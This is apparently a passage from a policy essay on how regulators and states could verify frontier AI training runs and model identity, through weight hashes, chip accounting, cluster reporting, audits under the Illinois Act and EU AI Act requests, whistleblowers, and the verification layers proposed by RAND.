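The Commission can close this gap without a new law. Each decision requesting access must specify the components and conditions, so it could require a hash of the supplied weights. Officials could then use their access to the hosting servers to hash the weights used to serve customers, and compare the two hashes. They should also record the hash and time of each test themselves, because the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, which might leave the provider with no record of which version the officials used.

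Under the same regulation, the European Commission has up to five years after the conduct in question to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for documents restart the period, which can normally extend to ten years. Investigators may therefore need the logs and weights of a model that customers stopped using long ago.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered copyright and missing training-data summaries. According to Mondaq, a second set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named its recipients. As described, neither set includes a request for developers to prove their compute figures or to match a test report to particular model weights. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

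The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. A false answer to the AI Office is therefore much riskier than a false statement in a voluntary report, and officials can reasonably give answers to the Office more weight.

Wilson Sonsini also notes that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Whether a new release gets the later deadline may depend on whether it counts as the same model as an older one. Dated records of the pre-training run would help settle this.

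The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York do not require audits. The Illinois Act covers companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so M alone would not bring its developer under the Act.

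The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related matters. The Act does not require the auditor to verify training compute or to check that a safety report concerns the weights on sale. The auditor might make that check anyway, with access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking but would have little reason to object if the auditor wrote down a hash.

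Incident reports under the Illinois Act have a similar gap, because developers do not have to give the model's name or version. They must file a report within 72 hours with the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The reporting system must also record whether the incident involved internal use, so an official could learn that an internal model was responsible without knowing which one.

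### Runs that nobody declared

All these checks start with a declared model or run, so they cannot rule out other runs, just as a training transcript cannot. To find undeclared runs, authorities need a list of everyone who could have carried one out and an account of how each of them used their chips.

One way to compile the list is to require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, as banks already have to identify their customers under money-laundering laws. Erben and colleagues note that the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. If M's developer appeared on such a list but had notified no model, the AI Office would know whom to ask. Companies that own their chips would not appear on the list.

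A map of large clusters would cover these companies. Officials could compile it from public announcements, mandatory reports and records of large chip sales. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but think such monitoring is best suited as a last resort against high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

The executive order set the reporting limit for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. M's 12,000 chips reach about an eighth of that, yet at 40 per cent utilisation they could pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days. An authority that wants to find every run above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs a far lower reporting limit.

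Chip accounting compares what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. Suppose M's developer owns 30,000 H100s. During M's main run, 12,000 trained M, 11,000 served customers and 5,000 did other declared research. That leaves 2,000 chips, or about 7 per cent, unaccounted for. They may have been broken, idle or waiting for installation, but in a full year at 40 per cent utilisation they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the EU threshold.

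The problem grows with the size of the company. Meta once announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. A 1 per cent error in accounting for them would leave 3,500 chips unexplained. In a year, those chips could perform 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than M's main run took. Serial numbers help because an inspector can check particular chips instead of relying on a total.

Unexplained chips are a reason to ask questions, but they prove nothing by themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, and only later with more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties.

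The engineers, managers and finance staff involved in a large run may know about it even if it appears in no filing. If 50 people knew of an undeclared run and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With ten people, it would be 18 per cent. Employees influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why large projects are harder to keep secret than small ones.

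The EU's general whistleblower directive already applies to breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough, and would protect employees of cloud companies as well as those of developers. The Illinois Act's own protections are narrower, covering employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. That may exclude a data-centre engineer who notices an unexplained computing job, but the state's general whistleblower law still applies to employees the Act doesn't cover.

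### Verification between states

A national regulator can fine a company that refuses to answer. States that agree on limits to AI development have no such authority over each other, so they would need checks that work even if another government wants to hide something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND based on existing studies and 18 expert interviews, divides the problem into four tasks:

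1. Confirm that each declared model and output came from the process the developer described.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. Account for the use of chips in known data centres.
4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden data centre or collection of chips.

The whole system is roughly as reliable as its weakest task, because a state that breaks the rules will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of the violations that the first three tasks are meant to detect, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The chance of catching a determined violator is then about 30 per cent, and better training transcripts would not raise it.

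The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three rely on technology. Security features inside the chips could record what they do. Devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a data centre did, while a trusted cluster re-ran samples of the declared work to check whether that work accounted for the total. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

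The paper gives no detection rates and says that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. The ratings below are therefore rough judgements, based on the strengths and weaknesses described in it and by Erben and colleagues.

| Method | Feasible now? | Intrusiveness | Likely reliability for large undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Technically yes, but it needs foreign cooperation | Moderate | Fairly good for rented chips, none for privately owned ones |
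| Map of large clusters | Largely | Low with public data, high with surveillance | Good for the largest sites, weaker for small ones |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Low | Uncertain, better when many people are involved |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Moderate | Uncertain, since people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Yes, possibly without the other state's consent | High | Uncertain and hard for third parties to check |
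| Power sensors with sample re-runs | Not yet | Moderate | Potentially good, but small runs fall within the margin of error |
| Network devices | Not yet | High | Potentially very good at known sites |
| Security features in chips | Partly, but current versions are probably not secure enough | High | Potentially the most precise |

Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each detected half of all violations would together detect 87.5 per cent. If all three relied on the same compromised chips, the second and third would add little.

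The proposals cover only activity that takes thousands of advanced chips for several months. A short fine-tune of M would usually be too small to notice, even if it changed what the model could do. The number of chips needed also falls as chips and algorithms improve, so, according to the paper, any fixed limit is unlikely to remain enforceable indefinitely. The paper presents verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against the capabilities that will later spread.

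### Objections and replies

As with registries, developers fear that their secrets could leak. But hardware records reveal less than architectural details do, and a regulator can learn a lot from chip counts and dates before asking for more. For more sensitive checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes trusted clusters like those for re-running training. The paper also warns that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, so it would limit checks to very large projects.

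The methods vary widely in cost. Comparing two compute figures takes an official perhaps an afternoon, and any major developer already carefully tracks its spending on chips. New sensors, secure clusters and replacement chips would be far more expensive. Illinois makes large developers share the cost of administering its law and pay for their own audits. A regulator with limited staff could run inexpensive checks on every filing and reserve full audits for cases where the figures conflict or the model is especially capable.

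An auditor may be less independent when the company it audits pays for the work. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit this problem by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring payment that depends on the result. The report must name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

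The EU's evaluations avoid this conflict of interest because the Commission appoints the experts. It must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with providers, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. For routine audits, a public body could choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would remove much of the conflict without charging taxpayers.

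Distributed training is the hardest objection to answer, because chip accounting is easiest when a run takes place in one large building. When developers train across several sites, a bill from one cloud company covers only part of the run, and a reporting rule based on the size of each building may miss the run entirely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses this by counting all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. A registry should count chips the same way, but authorities would have to combine records from several companies and countries, and today they have no common customer or run numbers to match them by.
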